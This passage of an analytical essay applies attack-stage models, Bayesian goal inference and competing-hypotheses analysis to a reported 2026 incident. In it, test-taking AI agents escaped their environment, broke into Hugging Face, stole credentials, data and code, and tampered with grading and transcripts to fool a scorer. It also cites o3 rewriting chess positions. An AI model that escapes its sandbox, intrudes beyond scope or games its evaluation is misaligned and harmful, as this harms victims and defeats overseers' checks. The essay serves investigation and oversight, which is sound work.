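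In that case the attacker is a person and an AI system is part of the target. MITRE has since added techniques that concern AI agents, such as corrupting an agent's stored memory, but these treat the agent as the victim or the instrument of somebody else's attack. They do not address the agent's own goals.

Stage models also work reasonably well when people direct an agent. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. People chose the targets and Claude did most of the hacking. Anthropic could describe the operation as a series of phases because people had set its purpose at the start.

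Several analysts of the Hugging Face incident also found the old stages adequate. The security company Elastic calls the path of the attack "familiar" and matches each stage to rules that would detect it. Krol, a commentator, writes that the attack "maps to Lockheed Martin 2011 end to end". They have a good case when a defender is deciding where to put alarms, since the agents did need credentials, a way in and a channel for commands. OpenAI is more cautious and tells organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks "proceed linearly". The sequence of events supports this, and the departures from the stage model matter most for inferring what the agents wanted.

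### The attack on Hugging Face, 8 to 13 July 2026

The table combines the reconstruction by Wijk and colleagues with OpenAI's list of key events. Times are in UTC, and the names are those the agents used on their message board. The last column gives the nearest stage of the kill chain.

| When | Who | What happened | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July, just after midnight | Agents taking the ExploitGym test | Reach the public internet through OpenAI's package store | None aimed at Hugging Face |
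| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent with an impossible task | Sets up the main message board and asks for ideas | None |
| 9 July, about 08:00 | The same agent | Notices a restricted dataset on Hugging Face from a similar test, and asks whether anyone has credentials | Reconnaissance |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Other agents | Run code in an outside customer's test environment at the cloud company Modal, which gives them easier internet access | Exploitation, of a different victim |
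| 10 July, about 09:40 | 38148c | Finds leaked Hugging Face credentials online and posts them on the board | Reconnaissance |
| 10 July, rest of the day | Various agents | Request access to private datasets, and get it in a few cases | None |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | 38148c | Uses a malicious dataset to make a Hugging Face server reveal files | Weaponisation, delivery and exploitation |
| 11 July, morning | CURRENT, MARB051 and hundreds of others | Repeat the method, organise the work on the board and join in | Exploitation |
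| 11 July, about 16:00 | JAN183411 | Runs commands on a Hugging Face server, then helps coordinate the attack | Exploitation |
| 11 July, evening | Several agents | Set up a tool for controlling captured machines, and spread to more of them | Installation, command and control |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents, including JAN183411 | Stop running at the same moment | None |
| 12 July, daytime | Remaining agents | Collect more credentials and download a private dataset of 731 MB | Actions on objectives |
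| 13 July | Remaining agents | Copy private source code, until Hugging Face locks them out | Actions on objectives |

Most of these events plausibly fit a stage of the kill chain, though often out of order. Hugging Face counted 3,779 actions on 9 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which places them under the escape from the test environment and command and control. It places the 1,135 actions of 10 July under reconnaissance, although reconnaissance is the first stage of the kill chain and command and control is the sixth.

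The order makes sense because on 9 July the agents wanted better internet access for their research into the test, and the route they built was already there when Hugging Face became the main target. Those 3,779 actions all happened before 38148c found the leaked credentials. In hindsight they belong to the intrusion, but an analyst who reads them as preparation for the attack assumes a plan that most of the agents did not yet have.

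The stages also overlapped. At about 15:00 on 11 July, one agent was testing another way to make a server leak data while other agents were already mapping the systems behind it. Hundreds of agents could do many jobs at once, whereas a small human team might have had to finish one before starting the next.

### An assigned test and an unplanned attack

The kill chain begins with an intruder picking a target, but OpenAI had assigned these agents a program to break into. Studying the program for weaknesses would count as reconnaissance and writing code to attack it would count as weaponisation, though OpenAI had asked for both. The same labels apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which the agents knew was out of bounds. An investigator can't tell the two attacks apart by stage alone, and also needs the instructions and the Diamond Model's victim feature.

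The attack also did not start as any agent's main project. PHASEONE, an agent that handed out hundreds of assignments, was mostly interested in three other projects: replacing the test's target programs with easier ones, tampering with transcripts, and tampering with the grading. The search for Hugging Face credentials seems to have begun with the agent that started the message board. Once the attack was under way, PHASEONE asked some agents to check whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the target programs. They found no connection, and PHASEONE seems to have lost interest.

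An early success drew the other agents in. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part when 38148c's malicious dataset first worked, and the share then rose quickly to over 90 per cent. MARB051, for instance, dropped a different project when it saw that the method had been reproduced. Activity jumped again around midday, as agents tried to get from reading files to running commands. A chart of the finished attack by stage would look like steady progress towards a target, but at each step the agents were mostly following up whatever had just worked.

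Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's first public account, said that "an autonomous AI agent system" had driven the intrusion "end to end". That was a fair description from the victim's side, but it suggests a unity that the agents' transcripts do not support.

### Agents that skipped the early stages

Hutchins and colleagues' rule that a late stage implies the earlier ones holds for the agents as a group, but not for each agent. OpenAI describes a GPT-5.6 Sol agent that took a Hugging Face credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. This agent had reached the last stage of the attack, but it had not itself found the credential, built the malicious dataset or broken into the server.

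This affects what an investigator can say about the agent's goal. Somebody who spends three days breaking into a system has shown how much they want what is inside. An agent that tries a working credential it found has shown much less, and may only have been curious whether it worked. If the investigator attributes every stage of the attack to the agent, its goal will look stronger and more settled than the evidence supports.

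Similar trouble arises when analysts group intrusions into campaigns. SANS's *Security Intelligence Defining APT Campaigns*, by a Lockheed Martin analyst, describes an intrusion by its identifying details within each of the seven stages, and the analyst's team tracks its adversaries on that basis. When several intrusions by human groups share a backdoor and an internet address, the likely explanation is one organisation with a continuing interest. But hundreds of OpenAI agents shared tools, credentials and a staging ground because any agent could copy them from the board. The overlap is good evidence that the agents were communicating, weaker evidence that they had a common plan, and weaker evidence still that they all wanted the same thing.

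### The missing end of the chain

The most informative stage also has the largest gap. An AI analyst working for Wijk and colleagues identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all eleven had stopped by early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the many runs that stopped together, so the eleven agents probably had no chance to hand in an answer.

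The attack continued without them. Hugging Face dated about 5,000 of its roughly 17,600 actions to 12 and 13 July, when the remaining agents took the private dataset and source code. In the kill chain, these downloads would count as actions on objectives, because the spies that Hutchins and colleagues had in mind normally want the data itself. For an agent trying to pass a test, a download is another intermediate step. One could infer its further aim from what it did with the file, for example whether it looked for answers or for information about the scorer, and whether it used what it found in a submission.

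An investigator who treats the last recorded stage of an attack as its goal will tend to conclude that the agents wanted whatever they got. OpenAI's report shows how easily the language of attack stages can lead to this mistake. It says that the agents gained higher privileges, moved through production systems and "successfully completed" their objectives. That is correct if the objective was access to Hugging Face's systems. But Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents' joint work was meant to find a general way to fool the scorer, which they still had not achieved by 13 July.

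### Steps that serve almost any goal

Credentials, internet access and administrator rights are as useful to an agent that wants a passing score as to one that wants to steal secrets, damage a company or copy itself to another machine. A log that shows an agent acquiring them is therefore weak evidence of which goal it had, however alarming the steps are. The log does show that the agent was capable of the attack and willing to break certain rules, which matters for deciding how to contain it.

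What an agent does once it has several options is a better guide to its goals. One OpenAI agent obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face machines. It went on using its stolen credentials, but as far as Wijk and colleagues know, it left the machines alone. A saboteur would probably have used the key. Stage models make such evidence easy to miss because they have no place for actions an intruder could have taken but didn't.

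Investigators can still use the stages if they fill them in separately for each agent. They can note beside each step whether the instructions allowed it, whether the agent found the means itself or got them from another agent, and what it did with the result. If the record stops partway through, they should leave the later stages blank.

An investigator would check the log for what the coding agent did after it deleted the monitoring module. If the agent used the unmonitored period to do something the monitoring team would have stopped, it took a step that an agent interested only in speed had no reason to take.

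## Calculating which goal best explains the actions

To estimate how probable an action is under a particular goal, an investigator needs a model of how an agent with that goal would behave. Psychologists and computer scientists have built such models for other purposes. These work well in simple mazes, but several of their assumptions do not hold for agents' logs.

### Planning run backwards

Goal inference means working out which goal would have led to an agent's actions, which is the reverse of planning actions to reach a known goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason this way. Sixteen volunteers watched a dot move through a maze with three marked targets. When the animation paused partway, they rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each target. In some mazes, the shortest routes to two of the targets were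 the same until the dot had passed a wall. The volunteers rated those two targets about equally likely up to that point, then clearly favoured one once the dot turned towards it.

The model that Baker and colleagues compared with these ratings has two parts. One is Bayes' rule, applied to a list of goals:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The term on the left is the posterior, the probability of the goal given the observed actions. The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees any actions. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get the posteriors, the observer calculates the product on the right for each goal, then divides each product by the sum of them all so that the posteriors add up to 1.

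The other part is a choice rule, which supplies the middle term:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action for that goal) ÷ (the same expression summed over all available actions)

In the maze, an action has a high value if it leaves the agent with a short path to the target. The odds that the agent picks an action grow exponentially with that action's value. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the better actions. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always takes the best action. An observer who assumes a high β will nearly rule out a goal after one detour, while an observer who assumes a low β will learn little from any single step.

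Calculating the value of every action is easy in a small maze but much harder in a large system. Ramírez and Geffner (2010) avoid this in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* by running an ordinary planning program twice for each candidate goal. One run finds the shortest plan that includes the observed actions, and the other finds the shortest plan that does not. The difference in length determines how probable the actions are under that goal. For example, suppose an agent is seen reading the scorer's code. If it could copy some answers in three steps without reading the code but would need nine steps if it read the code on the way, the six extra steps are evidence against copying as its goal.

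Both methods need a list of candidate goals, a list of available actions and a penalty for each action. Nobody can write these down in full for an agent with a command line and internet access. Investigators will therefore usually estimate the probabilities of the actions by judgement, or by counting what the agent does in similar situations.

### A calculation with three goals

Suppose an agent has broken into a server during a test. It may want to copy answers, to learn how the scorer works, or to gather access that it can use later. From similar incidents, the investigator gives these goals priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

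The agent's first logged action is a search for credentials. The investigator judges that an agent would do this 40% of the time whichever of the three goals it had. Multiplying each prior by 0.4 and dividing by the sum of the results gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 again, so the search isn't evidence for any one goal over the others.

Next the agent lists a folder that contains a file of answers and the scorer's code. It opens the code and ignores the answers.

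| Goal | Prior | Probability of this step | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy answers | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| Learn how the scorer works | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.73 |
| Gather access for later | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.16 |

The step is twelve times as probable for an agent interested in the scorer as for one that wants to copy answers, and three times as probable as for one gathering access. Copying answers would therefore overtake interest in the scorer only if its prior were more than twelve times as high, and gathering access only if its prior were more than three times as high. With priors of 0.8 for copying answers, 0.1 for interest in the scorer and 0.1 for gathering access, the posteriors are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, so interest in the scorer still leads but is only as likely as not. With priors of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the posteriors are 0.08, 0.31 and 0.62, and gathering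 access leads.

To see the effect of β, the investigator also has to say what else the agent could have done. Suppose it had three options, with these probabilities when β is 1:

| Goal | Opens the answers | Opens the scorer's code | Saves more credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy answers | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Learn how the scorer works | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Gather access for later | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

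Doubling β squares every entry, and the investigator then rescales each row so that it adds up to 1. Halving β takes square roots instead. With the original priors, the posteriors after the agent opens the code are:

| β | Copy answers | Learn how the scorer works | Gather access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.07 |

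The same log entry can leave the investigator nearly undecided or nearly certain, depending on β, which measures how reliably the agent acts on its goal. An investigator who estimates the probabilities by intuition is assuming a value of β, usually without noticing.

Baker and colleagues also use the posteriors to predict what the agent will do next, by averaging the predictions of each goal. If the agent comes to a similar folder, the chance that it opens the scorer's code again is

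0.10 × 0.05 + 0.73 × 0.6 + 0.16 × 0.2 ≈ 0.48

Before the first folder, the same sum gave about 0.25. The investigator can check such predictions against the rest of the log, which helps show whether the agent's real goal is missing from the list. The posteriors alone don't show this, because they add up to 1 whether or not the real goal is listed. If the agent now did something that had a probability of 0.01 under all three goals, such as deleting the folder, the posteriors would not change, but the investigator would have good reason to look for a fourth goal.

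Multiplying once for each repeated step is correct only if the steps are independent. If the agent passes over three answer files in three folders, multiplying three times raises the probability that it was interested in the scorer to about 0.98. But an agent that misread the naming scheme once, and so never recognised an answer file, would make the same choice three times for one reason. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites work showing that this is a general problem with the choice rule. The rule treats errors as random, so an agent that keeps making the same error looks as though it wants the result.

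### Mixed and changing goals

The calculation also assumes that the agent has only one of the three goals, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had several. Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the hour when recruitment peaked. The analyst found that 97 were interested in the scorer's code or how it worked, 89 in solutions or the records of other agents' runs, and 66 in credentials or shared infrastructure. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

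The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, and they think the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might open another agent's records either to get the solution they contained or to see how the scorer had treated it.

Inverse reinforcement learning can represent a mixture of goals. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward, a number that scores each action in each situation. The inverse problem is to work out the reward from the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first methods in 2000. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, the method looks for the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Later researchers mostly switched to a version of the exponential choice rule, which tolerates some bad choices. For the agent on the server, the reward might be

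reward = w₁ × answers copied + w₂ × facts learned about the scorer + w₃ × credentials gained

The investigator would look for the weights that make the agent's choices most probable. This requires many choices, preferably ones in which the agent had to give up one thing to get another. An agent that takes both the answers and the code reveals little about which it values more.

Even with unlimited data, an investigator cannot tell from a log how strongly an agent wanted something in absolute terms. Doubling all three weights has the same effect on the choice rule as doubling β, so an agent that wants things twice as much looks exactly like one that chooses more reliably. This is harmless when the investigator only needs to know which weight is largest.

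Goals may also change during a run. Baker and colleagues compared several versions of their model. One gave the dot a fixed goal, another allowed the goal to change after any step, and a third allowed stops on the way to a final goal. In the experiment with the paused animations, the version with changing goals matched people's ratings best, with the chance of a change set at 25 per cent per step. At that rate, the goal has only a 10 per cent chance of staying the same over eight steps, so early actions soon lose most of their weight.

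An agent's run is far longer than a walk through a maze, so its goal has more chances to change. If an agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing its goal after each action, it would have about a 15 per cent chance of keeping the same goal through 1,881 actions, the length of Anthropic's longest published timeline. An investigator who uses the first hour of a run to explain the last hour should therefore look for points where the agent's goal may have changed. These are sometimes easy to find in the Hugging Face attack, such as when MARB051 left another project to join in. That move is a new route to the same goal if the investigator defines the goal broadly as fooling the scorer, but it could count as a new goal under a narrower definition.

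### Telling a goal from a lack of skill

An agent that ignores a file of answers may not want them, or it may want them but be bad at finding them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone can never settle such questions. They write about a machine inferring what a human wants, but their proof applies to any agent.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes an agent by a reward R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, errors and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it. The paper's first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. This is proved by choosing a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is.

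At least three accounts perfectly fit the actions of the agent on the server. It may want to learn about the scorer and be good at doing so. It may want nothing at all and open files in this pattern anyway. Or it may want to avoid learning about the scorer but always pick the worst action for that purpose. More observation won't help, because all three accounts would still fit even if the observer knew what the agent would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

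Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an investigator cannot rule out the last two accounts by preferring the simplest one. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so the account of a perverse agent is about as simple as the account of a sensible one. The account of an agent that wants nothing is among the simplest of all. A realistic account, with its particular mixture of skills and blind spots, probably takes a longer program, though they argue for this only informally. They also acknowledge that a program's length depends on the language it is written in.

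People still judge each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as sensible behaviour, which they cannot have learned from observation alone. An investigator relies on such assumptions too, for example that an agent able to write a working exploit can also recognise a file called "answers". The result is no reason to abandon this assumption, but the investigator should write it down because the conclusion depends on it.

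Investigators of AI agents can also partly test the assumption by instructing the same model to copy answers from a similar server and counting how often it opens the right file. If it does so 95 times in 100, a blunder is a poor explanation for the agent's ignoring the file. The test still assumes that the model adopts the goal it is given.

Researchers sometimes skip this step. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study that set language models to play a strong chess program and counted how often they cheated. The study counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but a model that is bad at chess also makes unexpected moves. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's model o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of its games, something an ordinary lack of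 chess skill would not explain.

### The false belief about the scorer

An agent's beliefs are also unknown. In their experiments, Baker and colleagues assume the dot can see the whole maze, so its beliefs match reality. They sketch a more general model with separate beliefs but do not test it. Ramírez and Geffner likewise assume that the agent and the observer know the full starting situation. The Hugging Face agents did not know their full starting situation, and an observer who overlooked this could have misjudged what they wanted.

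To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must submit a flag, a piece of secret data that proves it broke into the target program. Within an hour of the main message board's creation, one agent suggested that the flags came from a formula anyone could work out from public information. Another agent later extracted its real flag and found that the formula produced it. From then on, agents could produce the correct flag for any task, including the impossible ones.

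The agents did not think this was enough, because they falsely believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. They got this belief from the ExploitGym paper and from their instructions, which claimed that they would fail if they used any vulnerability except the specified one.

Imagine an observer who knows how the scorer really works and sees only the agents' actions. An agent has a flag that would earn it a pass, but instead of handing it in, it spends days investigating the scorer and breaking into other systems. That seems pointless for an agent that wants to pass and quite natural for one that wants to gather access. To allow for mistaken beliefs, the observer has to average over what the agent might have believed:

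P(actions | goal) = the sum, over possible beliefs, of P(actions | goal, belief) × P(belief)

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.8 that the agent wants to pass and 0.2 that it wants access for later. An agent that wants to pass and knows the truth would act like this 1 time in 100. If it believes that the scorer reads transcripts, it would do so 60 times in 100. An agent that wants access would do so 20 times in 100 whatever it believed. (These numbers are invented too.)

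| Chance that the agent holds the false belief | Wants to pass | Wants access for later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The actions are the same in every row. An observer who assumes the agent knows the truth will conclude that it is probably collecting access, but one who allows an even chance that the agent has a false belief will conclude that it probably isn't.

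An investigator who is free to assume any belief can make any goal fit the actions, just as one who is free to assume any planner can, so a proposed belief needs its own evidence. Here, the agents' instructions and the paper show where the belief came from, and the belief explains several other things the agents did. Agents called one another "poisoned" once they had seen a flag obtained by the formula, because they thought the scorer would find the flag's first mention in the transcript. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task. When one agent asked about using a new method of faking tool outputs to fake the capture of its flag, the developers of the method told it to practise on harmless text first. These precautions would be unnecessary if the flag alone were enough.

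It is less clear exactly what the agents believed. They worked hard to disguise their actions but seemed unconcerned about their chains of thought, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. The agents may have believed that the scorer would see only their actions, or may never have considered the question. Smith and colleagues think that some uncertainty of this kind is unavoidable. They give the example of someone who arrives at the office and says they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact of the matter about whether that person believes the card is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house. An investigator can often stop at the level of detail that affects the agent's choices. Here, it is enough to know that the agents expected some kind of check on how they had obtained the flag.

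### Whether there is a stable goal to find

Every calculation so far has assumed that the agent has a goal and keeps it for more than a few steps. One way to check this is to score how well an assumed goal predicts the agent's choices, as in the measure from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. A simple version compares those predictions with guessing.

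Suppose the agent on the server faces the same three options ten times. It opens the scorer's code six times, opens the answers three times and saves credentials once. If its goal is to learn how the scorer works, and β is 1, these choices are about seven times as probable as they would be if the agent chose at random. Another agent opens the code four times and takes each of the other options three times. Even with the most favourable value of β, its choices are only 1.07 times as probable under the same goal as under random choice. The first agent behaves as if it had this goal, though not very consistently. The second shows almost no sign of it, but may have another goal that nobody has tested. A low ratio is evidence against one particular goal, and it would take low ratios for many goals to suggest that the agent has none.

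The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence on how steadily agents pursue their goals over several days. When the agent that started the message board was running out of budget, it passed its notes to PHASEONE, a newcomer with the same task. PHASEONE's aims were to make a flag look honestly obtained and to remove the traces of having seen one dishonestly. Its three main projects were different ways of doing this. An investigator who knew these aims on 9 July could have predicted much of what PHASEONE did over the next two days.

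Other agents are harder to describe. An agent stops running after it submits its answer, so it never learns how the scorer treated that answer. Agent 49903 proposed leaving a script on the agent's machine that would report to the message board when the scorer looked at the flag. The script could help only other agents, and it might interfere with the scoring and make the agent that left it fail. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it. 49903 prepared a more ambitious version but deleted it minutes before submitting its answer, because it estimated that the risk to its own result outweighed the benefit. Another agent, EARLY, still had a very large budget when other agents urged it to end its run early for a similar experiment. It agreed, reasoning that its own chances were probably close to zero because it had already seen its flag.

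A wish to pass its own test explains what 49903 did. It also explains why EARLY had little to lose, but not why EARLY volunteered. A wish to help the group explains what EARLY did, but makes 49903 look selfish. The goal "pass if you can, and otherwise help the others to pass" fits both. It fits a third agent, KAM1196A, less well. KAM1196A, which had also seen its flag, promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its task, tried to put it off for two hours, and seems to have given in when another agent told it that the result would save hundreds. An investigator could attribute the hesitation to a low β. But an investigator who explains away enough exceptions like this can keep any goal, and the predictions become weaker each time.

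An apparent goal may also be a habit. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation. Similarly, agents trained on many tests may have learned to look for a way round any scorer. An agent with a goal should stop when it learns that the workaround is unnecessary, whereas one with a habit might continue. No Hugging Face agent seems to have learned that the scorer did not read transcripts, so the incident does not show whether the agents had a goal or a habit.

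Summerfield and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, think researchers have been too quick to attribute goals to language models. They compare research on AI scheming, the secret pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers took this for a new phrase, but they had no estimate of how often such a pair of signs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, initially an enthusiast, recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He saw on the videos that the trainers were unintentionally prompting the right signs. Nim may only have learned that a stream of signs for food eventually brought food.

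In the AI research, Summerfield and colleagues find the same reliance on striking anecdotes, shortage of control conditions and lack of a clear account of what would count as scheming. In many experiments, researchers give a model two conflicting instructions inside a menacing story and report that it sometimes follows the wrong one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a choice between two desserts. If the model follows the wrong instruction just as often, the menacing story has not revealed a goal. They also doubt that a model has one character to which a goal could belong. A model that plays a harmful role convincingly has not shown that it would cause harm outside that role.

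Some of this criticism does not apply to the Hugging Face incident. No researcher wrote a story to lead the agents towards an attack, the agents' instructions ruled out other ways of getting the flag, and hundreds of agents took part. The investigators also counted behaviour across all the transcripts instead of only quoting examples. But the incident has no control group, and it shows much less about what the same models would do elsewhere. The warning about vocabulary also applies. Agents described their experiments as sacrifices and altruistic, and an investigator who repeats these words adopts an explanation without testing it.

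*If we had a misalignment warning shot* avoids many of these doubts because it defines a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across contexts. The essay reports, for example, that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that instructions did little to prevent this, but that it almost stopped when it was playing against a person. "It cheats at puzzles unless a person would lose as a result" is a useful description whether the model has a character, plays a part or follows a habit. The description can also be proved wrong if the model behaves differently on the next set of puzzles.

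This definition also makes Armstrong and Mindermann's result less troubling. If two accounts of an agent predict the same behaviour in every situation, an investigator who only wants to know what this agent will do next can use either. The difference matters when the developer changes the agent. Suppose one model means well but often misjudges what its user would allow, while another judges this correctly but doesn't care. They might behave identically today, but better judgement would correct the first model's behaviour and make the second more dangerous. A developer about to train a more capable successor therefore needs to know which one it has.

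## Weighing rival explanations in a matrix

All of these calculations start from a list of possible goals, and people are bad at drawing up such lists. Richards Heuer's matrix method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, is meant to compensate for this. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) draws on experiments by cognitive psychologists. Researchers have since tested the method itself, with mostly disappointing results.

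### Heuer's eight steps

The book's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, gives analysts eight steps:

1. List the hypotheses. A group of people with different backgrounds should do this, and should write down every possibility before judging any of them. More than seven may be too many to handle.
2. List the evidence, including assumptions and anything one would expect to see but doesn't.
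3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark how well it fits each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and move evidence that fits all of them equally well to a separate list.
5. Work down the columns and rank the hypotheses, looking first at the evidence against each.
6. Find the few items on which the ranking depends, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
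7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, including the ones that lost.
8. Say in advance what new evidence would change the judgement.

Analysts should drop a hypothesis only when there is evidence against it, not merely because it lacks support. Heuer gives the example of India's nuclear tests in 1998, which came after American intelligence agencies had reported no indication of a test in the near term. The agencies should have asked whether they could expect to see any sign if India was hiding its preparations. Similarly, before writing that there is no evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack concealed a further aim, an investigator should ask whether such an aim would have appeared in the transcripts.

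Heuer ranks hypotheses by the evidence against them because supporting evidence is so easy to find. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but not which illness it is, because a high temperature fits too many of them. Similarly, a plus in the matrix means that the evidence is probable if the hypothesis is true, but the evidence may be just as probable under every rival, so a long column of pluses can be worthless. A minus means that the evidence is improbable if the hypothesis is true, and since the evidence did turn up, some rival usually explains it better.

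Bayes' rule doesn't justify ignoring the pluses, though. If an item has a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.3 under another, it should shift the odds by a factor of three in favor of the first. An analyst who marks these as a plus and a zero, then counts only minuses, will record no shift. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives a starker example using a later version of the method, in which analysts score each item from −2 to 2 and add up only the negative scores. A hypothesis with four scores of 2 and one of −2 ranks below a hypothesis with three zeros, a 1 and a −1, even though hardly any evidence supports the second.

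They suspect that the rule comes from a misuse of the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas about science. Popper was discussing universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan disproves. One item of evidence can rarely disprove a claim about a country's weapons programme or an agent's motive so conclusively. Heuer does call the count of minuses only a rough ranking, because some items matter more than others.

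### Five explanations for the Hugging Face attack

The agents may have wanted to copy answers, to learn how the scorer worked, or to gather access for its own sake. They may have been obeying or helping other agents, or they may have believed the test permitted the attack. The table compares these explanations using evidence from Wijk and colleagues, but the ratings are illustrative and not theirs. A double sign marks a strong fit or a strong conflict, and 0 means the evidence hardly bears on the hypothesis.

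| Evidence | Copying answers | Learning how the scorer worked | Gathering access for its own sake | Obeying or helping other agents | Believing it was permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in and took private data | + | + | + | + | + |
| They could already work out the flag for any task | −− | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| They wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −− |
| Most of their earlier joint work was on fooling the scorer | − | ++ | − | + | 0 |
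| They shared credentials and methods freely | − | 0 | − | ++ | 0 |
| PHASEONE seemed to lose interest when agents found no link to the test's programs | 0 | 0 | − | − | 0 |
| An agent dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner when another agent objected | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | − |
| No agent tried to alert a human | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| **Minuses** | **4** | **0** | **3** | **1** | **3** |

The break-in raised the alarm, but every hypothesis predicts it, so step 4 would move it to the separate list.

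The main evidence against copying answers as the agents' goal is that they could already work out their flags. "Answer" could also mean a worked solution, meaning code that gets the flag through the specified vulnerability. An agent might have wanted one to make its result look honest, but many agents were already very confident that their tasks had no such solution.

The agents' own reasoning counts against the idea that they thought the attack was permitted. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. One agent refused to take part, calling the activity malicious. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of the test.

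However, they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts. If they read 30 chosen at random and found no agent that thought the attack was permitted, up to 10 per cent of the agents could still have thought so, at 95 per cent confidence. With only 10 transcripts, the limit is 26 per cent. The double minus is therefore fair for the agents as a group, but some of them may have been mistaken.

The email incident also suggests that the agents didn't believe everything was allowed. An agent had found email credentials in a hacked test environment and considered writing to the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. It asked for consent on the message board. 38148c, the agent that had found the leaked Hugging Face credentials, objected that the email would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person into giving access, and the first agent obeyed. If the agents had believed everything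 was allowed, they would have had little reason to argue about where to stop.

An analyst looking only for support could still make a case for permission, because no agent reported the attack to a human, though a search of all the transcripts found three to six that considered alerting someone. But agents that knew the attack was wrong also had reasons to stay silent. One thought it was not its task to report exposed credentials, and others saw no way to reach anybody.

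### How much the ranking depends on one row

The explanation "learning how the scorer worked" has no minuses, and "obeying or helping other agents" has one. That minus comes from the row on PHASEONE, an agent whose interest appeared to fade while hundreds of other agents were still attacking. An agent that mainly wanted to help them, or to collect access, would probably have continued.

This is weak evidence. PHASEONE's transcript ends shortly afterwards, so the agent may have run out of budget. It was also only one agent, and not a main coordinator of the attack. Another analyst might reasonably give the scorer hypothesis a minus here too, because the missing link to the test's programs did not rule out finding clues about the scorer. Disregarding this evidence or adding that minus would leave the two leading hypotheses tied.

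The tie makes sense because the two explanations are compatible. An agent can help others by learning how the scorer works. JAN183411, which first ran commands on a Hugging Face server, reasoned that other agents' logs might contain something new, that it had a large budget, and that it could "help broader ecosystem". Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting to share.

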